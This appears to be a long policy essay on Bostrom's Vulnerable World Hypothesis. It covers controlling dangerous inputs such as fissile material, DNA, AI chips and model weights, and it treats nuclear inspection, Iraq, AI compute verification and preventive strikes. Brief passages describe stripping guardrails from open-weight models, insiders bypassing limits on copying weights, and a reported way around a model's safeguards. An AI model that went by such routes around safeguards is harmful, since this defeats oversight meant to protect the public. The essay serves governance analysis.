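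There are exceptions. When a dangerous technique is new, perhaps only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can use it, and screening applicants for those jobs could noticeably reduce the risk for several years. In Type-2a cases, the dangerous actors may be a handful of states, so making even a few of them more peaceful would help a great deal.

Bostrom therefore turns to policing and governance. Preventive policing means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. In its most intensive form, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone would wear a recording device. Whether preventive policing could work depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether observers can tell them apart from activities that should stay legal. It does not solve Type-2a problems and may make them worse, because the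 bloodiest wars between states have relied on governments with strong control over their own populations.

Global governance would deal with conflicts between states and with states that refuse to police their people. Bostrom argues that if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for any country to go without the necessary controls, even one that refuses them because it values personal freedom or has a constitutional right to privacy. This is close to an argument for disarming people without their government's consent.

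### What the argument adds to the problem of threats

Extortion is one of the motives Bostrom lists for destroying a city, alongside ideological hatred, revenge, delusion and curiosity. He points to hackers who have shut down city services to extort money. Most extortionists are not part of the apocalyptic residual, because they want to enjoy what they gain. They still add to the danger, because some will carry out their threats.

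The residual changes the comparison between paying, refusing and disarming. Suppose a release costs 1,000, as in the extortion model's illustrative numbers, but the group will release the pathogen whether or not the coalition pays. Paying then gains nothing, and refusing costs the full 1,000. An attack that costs 30 is worth making if it has more than a 3% chance of success. Against an extortionist, the same attack needed an 86% chance of success to be better than paying.

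The coalition would rarely know which kind of group it faced. Somebody who intends to release a pathogen anyway might demand computing capacity first, to gain time or to build something worse. If one threatener in ten is like this, the expected costs become:

| Response | All threateners want a concession | One in ten will attack regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every year | 100 | about 190 |
| Refuse, if an extortionist carries out 2% of threats | 20 | 118 |
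| Disarm, with a 90% chance of success | 80 | 85 |

Refusal was the best response to a probable bluff, but disarming is better if even a small proportion of threateners want the destruction itself. The table covers only people who announce themselves. Someone who wants a pandemic and nothing else has no reason to send a message or a sample, so the coalition would have to find that person without either.

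### One superpower as a solution

Bostrom writes that, for the hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a stabilization scheme on the rest of the world in a sufficiently dire emergency. This might be faster than negotiating an agreement. He adds that a state with such an advantage would presumably already provide a weak or latent form of global governance.

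The coalition in the pathogen case would have only part of what this requires. It could force governments to accept its rules, but it would also need preventive policing in every country, including its own members. It would have to do this policing itself or make local governments do it.

Bostrom thinks such a system would take many years to build but might be needed with only days' or hours' warning. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. He suggests that governments could build the capacity in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he admits this would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

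Bostrom says that the hypothesis provides a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not recommend either measure, and says the paper does not settle whether either would be desirable overall. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages because they are already well known, and warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak.

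Many people have read Bostrom as an advocate of mass surveillance anyway. He presented the hypothesis in the TED conversation *How civilization could destroy itself* in April 2019, and the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported it under the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. He told Cherwell that "this paper doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and that it identifies what a general ability to survive a black ball would require. The distinction is real, but the paper leaves few alternatives for anyone who thinks a black ball is likely.

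### Do enough people want mass destruction?

Very few people want to kill millions for its own sake. Those who do are probably less capable and less well connected than groups with ordinary political aims, which a government can sometimes bargain with. For decades, people have also had the means to do very serious damage, yet nothing near the 15% threshold has happened.

Bostrom would reply that even a tiny fraction of a large population is a lot of people. The reassuring record also comes from a period when mass destruction was difficult. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

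His figure of one in a million is a guess, though, and he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would launch a malicious cyberattack. The objection is also stronger for some weapons than for others. A plot that needs five skilled people works only if all five share a very rare motive and none of them informs the police. The rarity of the motive would offer much less protection if one unskilled person could carry out the attack alone.

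### Might the technology never arrive?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, called the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. The two hypotheses could both be true, because Bostrom's threshold is lower than the end of civilization. This could happen if, for example, some technology were certain to kill a fifth of humanity but could not kill everyone.

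Nielsen asks whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple, easily followed and nearly ungovernable ways to cause immense destruction. No ordinary test can answer this question, because it covers every technology people might ever develop. Even if a cheap invention killed everyone, that would not prove the outcome had been almost inevitable.

Some people argue that a very easy recipe for catastrophe would already have occurred by chance. Nielsen replies that chance explores very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the science can search directly for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there. Once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them might be able to set the whole surface alight with a strong spark and a little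 oxygen. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this example, but it shows how a danger could go unsuspected until people understood enough to cause it.

Existing weapons give some support to the worry. Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion costs only about $50,000, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. Fissile material is hard to produce, which protects the world, but no general law guarantees that the next weapon will have a similar obstacle.

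Bostrom can accept most of this uncertainty, because he claims only that the case for prevention is proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. Someone who gives it a 1% chance has a fiftieth as much reason to support strong policing as someone who gives it 50%. Even that much reason could matter with a billion lives at stake, but the drawbacks of the policing would be certain.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that people could avoid the dangerous branches. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing every part in detail. Bostrom has already given a partial answer. He argues that risk assessment helps only if it leads to some other countermeasure, and that it can add to the danger by showing people where to look. A good map of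 black-ball technologies would also be useful to the apocalyptic residual.

### Could defences come first?

Better vaccines, protective equipment or treatments might make a pathogen harmless without any surveillance. If defences tend to appear alongside dangers, faster progress could be safer, because it would shorten the time between a weapon and its remedy.

Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability ends once people can stop the damage at reasonable cost. But a defence has to be deployed as well as invented, and an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. He also thinks there may be no adequate protective technology against some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a period of extremely rapid invention would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe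 for many years, though some of the new technology would protect people.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. A technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability only if it would very probably devastate civilization under present conditions, so a pathogen that an affordable vaccine could stop in time does not qualify. This definition makes it easy to show that Type-1 vulnerabilities require drastic measures, but it gives no evidence of how common they are. A dominant power with excellent AI might find that it can defend against many technologies that seemed likely to devastate civilization, and it would have good reason to try such defences before drastic measures.

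### Could oppression create attackers?

Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as roughly fixed, while Ćirković thinks that totalitarian rule and ideology produce a significant part of it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance becomes oppressive, oppression radicalizes more people, and governments respond with more surveillance. His evidence is a novel and scholarship on totalitarian societies. He gives no data on what has motivated actual mass attackers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

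The number of people who want destruction matters much more once policing is good. Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual would remove only 5% or 10% of the risk describes a world without effective policing, so it doesn't show that doubling the residual would add about as little risk in a well-policed one. Suppose 8,000 people would each try once to release a pathogen, a single release would cause a catastrophe, and the police stop each attempt independently with a probability of 99.9987%. The chance of stopping them all is about 90%. If harsh policing doubled the number of attackers, that chance would fall to about 81%, so the risk of catastrophe would nearly double. A dominant power that relied on policing would therefore have a strong reason not to create more people who want destruction.

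Bostrom concedes in a note that stronger policing or governance could in theory increase a civilization's total vulnerability. Ćirković concedes that something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

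## Controlling dangerous inputs and inspecting those who hold them

Few plants in the world can make the plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed for a real nuclear weapon. A government that controls an ingredient like this can prevent a weapon without knowing who wants to build it or watching everybody. Such control fails in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario because the ingredients are everywhere.

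Denying people a weapon by controlling its inputs depends on finding an input that is scarce, detectable and hard to replace. If it is scarce, the government has only a few suppliers to supervise. If it is detectable, somebody will probably notice a theft or a secret plant. If it is hard to replace, people who cannot buy it have no other way to make the weapon. When an input fails one of these tests, control usually delays the weapon instead of preventing it, though a delay can be valuable if people use it to prepare a defence.

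### Four inputs compared

Fissile material, the plutonium or uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, passes these tests better than most things. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the reactors and plants that produce it are typically large, few in number and slow to operate. Turning the material into a bomb is a much smaller activity, which a state can disguise as testing conventional explosives, so it makes sense to concentrate controls on the material.

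Synthetic DNA is harder to control. Companies make it to order and can check each order against the sequences of known pathogens and refuse any that match. But each company sees only its own orders, biologists buy DNA for ordinary research every day, and dangerous pathogens also exist in nature and in laboratory freezers. Screening might have stopped the eleven people from buying what they needed, but it can't stop them from growing more of a sample they already have.

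Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare advanced AI chips to uranium. The comparison is partly right, because few companies can make the best chips, developers need many thousands of them to train a leading model, and inspectors can count them. But chips have far more civilian uses than plutonium, and most of their owners are harmless. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma states face in trying to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones. Chips also differ from uranium in that their most dangerous product, a trained model, can be moved without them, and other people can then run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

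That product is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that give an AI model its abilities. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original intact, so an inventory can't reveal the theft the way it can reveal missing plutonium.

| Input | Scarcity | Detectability | Substitutes | After a theft |
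|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Few plants can make it | Radioactive, and theft leaves a gap in the inventory | None for a nuclear weapon | Police can recover it |
| Synthetic DNA | Many suppliers | Mainly through order records | Samples from nature or laboratories | The thief can grow more |
| Advanced chips | Few makers | Countable, and large clusters use a lot of power | Older chips in larger numbers | Police can recover them |
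| Model weights | Scarce while secret | Copying leaves no gap | A similar model from another developer | Copies can spread without limit |

A dominant power could therefore rely on denial most for nuclear weapons and least for pathogens and AI models, which small groups are more likely to get.

### How long secrecy about AI models lasts

A developer that keeps its model's weights secret and sells access over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. It has to protect the weights from thieves, and one simple method is to limit how much data a server can send out. At one gigabyte a day, a terabyte file would take a thousand days to copy out. An employee with physical access to the server could bypass that limit, and Hendrycks and colleagues list insider threats among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

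Publishing a model's weights ends all of this control. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on a private machine with no connection to its maker. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), users can also remove the model's guardrails. A court could order every website to delete the file, but nobody can recall the copies on private drives.

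Some of the best developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so secrecy protects a capability only until an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. In cyber capabilities, Britain's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

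These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the larger figure is probably closer to the real difference in ability.

If a closed model gained a dangerous skill tomorrow, a freely available one would probably have it within four to ten months. That is long enough to fix many software flaws, but too short to develop a vaccine, test it and get it to billions of people at the usual speed. A particular skill could spread faster or more slowly than average.

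Each new closed model starts a new period of secrecy, but the delay covers only skills that earlier models lacked. Anyone who kept a copy of an earlier model can still use that model's skills.

The safeguards on these models vary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a U.S. government testing body, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models tested for comparison, and that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrower gap between open-weight and frontier models gives defenders less time to prepare.

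Defenders can use open models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. This seems right for hospitals, and the argument is even stronger for pathogens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sensibly recommends using a delay of a few months in broad access to capabilities that favour attackers to strengthen defences.

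All these measurements come from a market in which companies compete closely and some choose to publish. A coalition far ahead of everyone else would have a longer lead, but it would still have to stop every capable developer from publishing, and it could lose its lead in a day if somebody stole and released its weights.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A state can quickly deny access to a model whose weights are secret. On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees there. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

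The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic, which was not a neutral judge, said that other public models could do the same work and that recalling every model with a flaw like this would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

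The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used a confidential notice that tells a company it now needs a licence to export something. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the model's users send questions and get answers without ever seeing the weights. The department had explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a great many answers, a method called distillation, but the Review considers this argument weak. The government had also weakened its position in May 2025 by rescinding a rule that would have created an export category for model weights. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law.

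MeriTalk reports that Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Customers began regaining access to the models the next day, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The order took effect fast because one company held the only authorised copies, was subject to American law, and complied. It would have achieved nothing against a model that people had already downloaded, and the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models reportedly does not cover open ones. The order also cut off everyone who used the models for defence, and nobody has shown that it prevented an attack.

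### How nuclear inspection works

Governments have far more experience denying access to fissile material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of their nuclear material. In exchange, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and every member agrees to negotiate towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

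The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent for a dominant power disarming others while keeping its own weapons, although the non-nuclear states joined it by choice. Inspection is also unequal. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains that the five nuclear-weapon states accept inspection only at selected facilities, under voluntary offers. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept inspection of particular items.

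The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants, and inspectors visit to check that each plant matches its design. The operator then keeps accounts of the material. Inspectors take the amount present at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They call any difference "material unaccounted for".

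Measurement errors make this much less exact than banking. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the error in its yearly balance is typically 1%, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a false alarm rate of 5% and want a 95% chance of noticing a theft, the theft has to be about 3.3 times the typical error, or about 260 kilograms. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. Balancing the accounts more often helps, but a large plant could still lose several bombs' worth of plutonium without inspectors being able to prove it from the accounts.

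Nuclear inspectors use seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which record what happens between visits. They also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, since a few particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owners declared. A state might replace missing fuel with dummies, borrow material from another site for the day of the inspection, or falsify its records. These tricks are harder when inspectors combine methods and arrive at short notice.

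The IAEA bases its detection goals on how much material a bomb needs and how quickly a state could use it. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. "Conversion time" is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if everything else were ready. The detection goals below come from an earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary and apply to states where the agency has not concluded that all nuclear material has been declared.

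| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in pure compounds, such as oxides | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

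*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which is the time needed to turn nuclear material into bomb parts. Monthly inspections don't meet this standard for plutonium metal, because a state that took the metal the day after one inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next. They can still deter a government that fears the response if it is caught, but they can't guarantee that anyone will have time to stop the bomb.

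Accounting also covers only what a state has declared. In the early 1990s inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear work in several states that had accepted full safeguards. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, under which a state reports on more of its activities, including uranium mining, and gives inspectors access to more places. The agency can also request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but if the state refuses, someone other than the inspectors has to decide what to do. North Korea refused such a request in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

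### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq is the best-known case of disarmament through coerced inspection. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear programme, and kept economic sanctions in place. A new body, UNSCOM, inspected the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA inspected the nuclear programme. Iraq had just lost the war and had little choice about admitting the inspectors.

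Iraq concealed much of its nuclear work from the United States before the war. For years afterwards, it hid parts of that programme and most of its biological one from the most intrusive inspections yet attempted. Coe and Vaynman relate that these came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected because of a family dispute, so the inspectors needed luck to uncover them.

Relations grew worse, and the inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. In 2002 U.S. intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. They had almost no direct evidence and relied on the presumption that a state so good at hiding things would leave little to find. The United States invaded in 2003 and sent the Iraq Survey Group to search the country. The group found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by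 1996, but that its government had planned to restart them once sanctions ended and had kept the people who knew how.

So the inspectors and sanctions had worked, at least while they lasted, and a hostile government had lost its weapons without an occupation. But the inspectors never convinced the United States of this, and years after Iraq had disarmed, the United States went to war mainly to disarm it. In the extortion model's terms, the attacker took on all the losses of an attack to remove a weapon that Iraq no longer had.

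### Why proof can be dangerous to give

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors, even though he had nothing to hide, because he was trying to stay alive. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons also ran his personal security. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites like these, and in captured recordings his officials discuss the danger to the regime. Coe and Vaynman reject the common explanation that he wanted Iran to believe he was still armed, citing research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it and a good deal against it.

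Coe and Vaynman generalise this into a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must learn enough to show that the inspected state is complying, but not so much that their own side would rather attack than keep the agreement.

Their model puts the need for transparency roughly as follows. A state considers a secret weapons programme that costs *k* a year and has a chance λ of succeeding in any year. The weapon would gain it *G*. A deal is worth *S* because it spares both sides an arms race or a war, and monitoring has a chance τ of detecting the programme within the year. Leaving out discounting, the deal can deter cheating when

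[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The bracket on the left is the chance that the programme comes to light, either because it succeeds or because someone detects it, and *S* is what the cheater then loses. The right side is the expected gain from trying. With illustrative values of 100 for *S*, 500 for *G* and 10 for *k*, deterring a programme with a 10% chance of success each year requires a detection chance of about one in three. If the chance of success is 20%, the required detection chance rises to seven in eight. AI will probably speed up many weapons programmes, so inspection would have to become much more intrusive just to deter as well as it does now.

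Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could safely accept as much inspection as necessary. Debs and Monteiro had earlier attributed preventive wars to the difficulty of seeing whether a state is arming. Coe and Vaynman add that a state can usually solve that problem by admitting inspectors, and that it refuses when it expects the other side to take advantage of what they learn.

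History gives this some support. Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted the inspections that limits on aircraft and armies would have required, partly because they would have shown France how weak British forces were. In the 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept its own proposal. The two countries signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, after American negotiators devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of permitted missiles.

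Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off can therefore arise in very important cases, but it did not necessarily cause all of this spending, since rivals had other reasons to arm.

Coe and Vaynman also believe that enough inspectors could have convinced the United States that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, whereas Debs and Monteiro doubt that any inspection could have proved this. As evidence, Coe and Vaynman cite the Iraq Survey Group, which settled the question at modest cost. But it did so after the invasion had removed the government, and nobody knows whether a government could have allowed such a thorough search and stayed in power.

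### Inspection by a power that may strike

This trade-off is about as severe as it can be when the dominant power reserves the right to strike. In the extortion model, raising an attack's chance of success from 80% to 90% made attacking a better option than paying. Inspectors who found one more laboratory might raise the chance by that much, leading a power that would have paid to attack instead. The laboratory's owners can foresee this, so they have the most reason to keep inspectors out of the sites that most need inspecting.

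Refusing inspectors is also dangerous, because a power that expects cheating will take the refusal as evidence of it. American officials read Saddam's refusals this way, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that he might be protecting himself. A weak state facing a dominant power could therefore make an attack more likely whether it admits inspectors or refuses them.

A promise not to use what inspectors learn would raise the commitment problem again. The dominant power could instead rely on inspectors from a neutral body who report only whether the weak state is complying. But the weak state would have to trust that the body is neutral and that the dominant power has not infiltrated it, and after UNSCOM it would have reason to doubt both. Sensors that check for only one thing, like the one at the missile factory, are more promising because the inspected state can examine them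 beforehand. The weaker side might still insist on building the sensor itself, because an actor with far better AI might hide something in it that the weaker side could not find.

Inspections can also exclude the most sensitive sites. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors close access to reactors and enrichment plants but not to military bases. Parts of this compromise lasted until Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in 2025. Coe and Vaynman argue that critics who wanted perfect transparency were asking for a deal that Iran could not safely accept.

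A sufficiently dominant power might not face the trade-off. If its satellites, spies and AI systems already showed it everything an inspector could see, a weak state would expose no new targets by admitting inspectors. But the weak state would have lost its security before the inspectors arrived.

None of this works well for the eleven people with the pathogen, because they have no government to sign an agreement and no declared laboratory to visit. Inspectors could reach them only through the companies and laboratories that supplied them, which would be subject to some form of regulation.

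### Checking limits on AI

A dominant power might want to verify that nobody else was training a dangerous AI model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that large training projects are probably easy to detect at present, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. In being easy to detect, such projects resemble the battleships of the 1920s. Running a model that somebody has already downloaded is harder to detect, like converting civilian aircraft into bombers, since a few ordinary-looking machines may be enough.

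Governments use export licences to control where advanced chips go, but it is harder to know where the chips are after a sale. One remedy is to have each chip respond to a coded signal from a server whose location is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but can't make it seem closer. Hendrycks and colleagues class adding location functions to chips as a well-defined technical task, but say that enforcing export controls and checking that owners have scrapped their old chips require constant adaptation.

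Data-centre inspection would resemble nuclear inspection. The owner would declare the chips, and inspectors would count them, seal the racks and compare electricity use with the declared work. A centre with 100,000 chips that each draw a kilowatt needs at least 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company or a satellite. These techniques are ordinary, but no international body has the right to use them in data centres.

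Inspectors can count chips without learning what the chips are computing. To check the workload, they could use something like a tax audit. The operator would keep a tamper-proof record of each stage of its computing, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stages and compare the results. If 5% of the stages were false, checking 60 would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. But to rerun a stage, inspectors need the model and its data, which the owner wants to protect. They could do the work on sealed machines that both sides trust, if anyone can build them. Barnett and Scher's catalogue of about 400 research questions includes how governments could monitor even the computing power they know about, and how viable it is to govern AI through computing power.

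Testing finished models is the most developed part of AI inspection, as the work of AISI and CAISI shows. One advantage of published weights is that a government can examine them without anyone's permission. Testing a secret model requires its owner's cooperation, and testing one model provides no evidence about others the owner has not disclosed.

Employees may reveal activity that instruments miss, as Saddam Hussein's son-in-law did. A large AI project needs engineers, electricians and security staff, any of whom could tell an inspector about an undeclared training run. No treaty gives them a protected way to do so, and a state could punish them as spies. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project may also need fewer people who understand what it is doing.

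## Destroying weapons programmes by force

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. No other state has come closer to being a dominant power deciding whether to disarm a rival in advance. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear materials, but the two countries could not agree on terms. After that, it could probably have kept its monopoly only by attacking the Soviet Union.

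Some Americans were willing to destroy another country's atomic weapons programme by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would not let any country it did not fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy that country's capacity to make them before they became a threat. President Truman never adopted this policy.

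One reason was that an attack would probably have failed. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the existing plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% and might kill 2.7 million people. The committee expected that the bombing would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

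NSC 68, a secret strategy review that officials gave Truman in April 1950, considered preventive war and rejected it. The monopoly had ended by then, but the United States still had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful. The review repeated the military objection and added that a long war would destroy free institutions in Western Europe. It also held that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, who would doubt that the war was just. Even more people abroad would doubt it, so the United States would find it hard to build a satisfactory international order after winning. The review did accept a preemptive strike if a Soviet attack was about to arrive.

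The military objection depended on how little the bombs of 1949 could do. A power with AI good enough to disable the whole Soviet army in a day could have ignored this objection, but would still have had to govern or live beside the people it had attacked.

Timing an attack would have been difficult too. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. A government that relied on that estimate and planned to wait until the last safe moment would have been almost four years too late.

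### When states attack nuclear programmes

States have attacked nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) compiled the known cases up to 2000 in which a state made or seriously considered such an attack, and tested statistically what made this more likely. States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country they had already fought, a highly autocratic country, or one whose foreign policy interests differed from their own. The prospect of retaliation did not deter them, and worries about international condemnation seemed to make little difference.

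Some cases fit that last result poorly. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann describes how India planned to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but held back partly because its officials feared condemnation. The United States decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. Perhaps fear of the consequences often stops governments from carrying out attacks but not from planning them, and the data include plans as well as attacks.

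Fuhrmann and Kreps then studied whether attacks work, using 16 cases from 1942 to 2007. They counted any case where a state used force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons programme to delay the bomb. They found some evidence that peacetime attacks had delayed the target's programme, though only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because bombers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

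These results come from very few cases, and the attackers chose them. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel. Each hit a country that had concentrated its programme at one site and was not close to a bomb. Israel may have attacked these countries partly because a single raid could do so much damage, and the results therefore probably make strikes look more effective than they would be against a typical programme. The attacks that governments considered and rejected, such as those on China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, would probably have had worse results, but no study can measure what they would have achieved.

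The wartime cases may mislead in the opposite direction. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr several times in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against the Iranian economy, so those raids are a poor test of what a dedicated effort could do.

The successful strikes came well before the target was close to a bomb. At that stage, the attacker has the least evidence that the target will ever build one, and an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

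### Two reactors, in Iraq and Syria

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined an Israeli request for the United States to bomb it. He thought the mission would be militarily easy but expected a severe backlash if the United States attacked a sovereign country without warning. Few leaders condemned Israel for the 2007 strike.

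The two raids were militarily similar, but the targets responded differently. Iraq had declared its reactor, and international inspectors and French technicians had access to it. After the raid, Iraq had the money and scientists to start again in secret. Syria had hidden its reactor and depended on a foreign supplier. It bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning what had been there, and nobody has shown that it tried to build another. Israel did not publicly admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's government not to retaliate.

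The strike on al-Kibar also removed the risk that others would seize the reactor, whatever Syria's government intended to do with it. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State later captured the region around the site. The group might not have been able to use a reactor, but the government could no longer have guarded it.

### Did the 1981 strike buy time?

Many American officials came to believe that the Osirak raid had kept Iraq from having nuclear weapons by the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Jeremy Tamsett, who gives the most careful defence of this view, argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from making plutonium in a reactor to trying to enrich uranium, which was too difficult for Iraq to finish in time.

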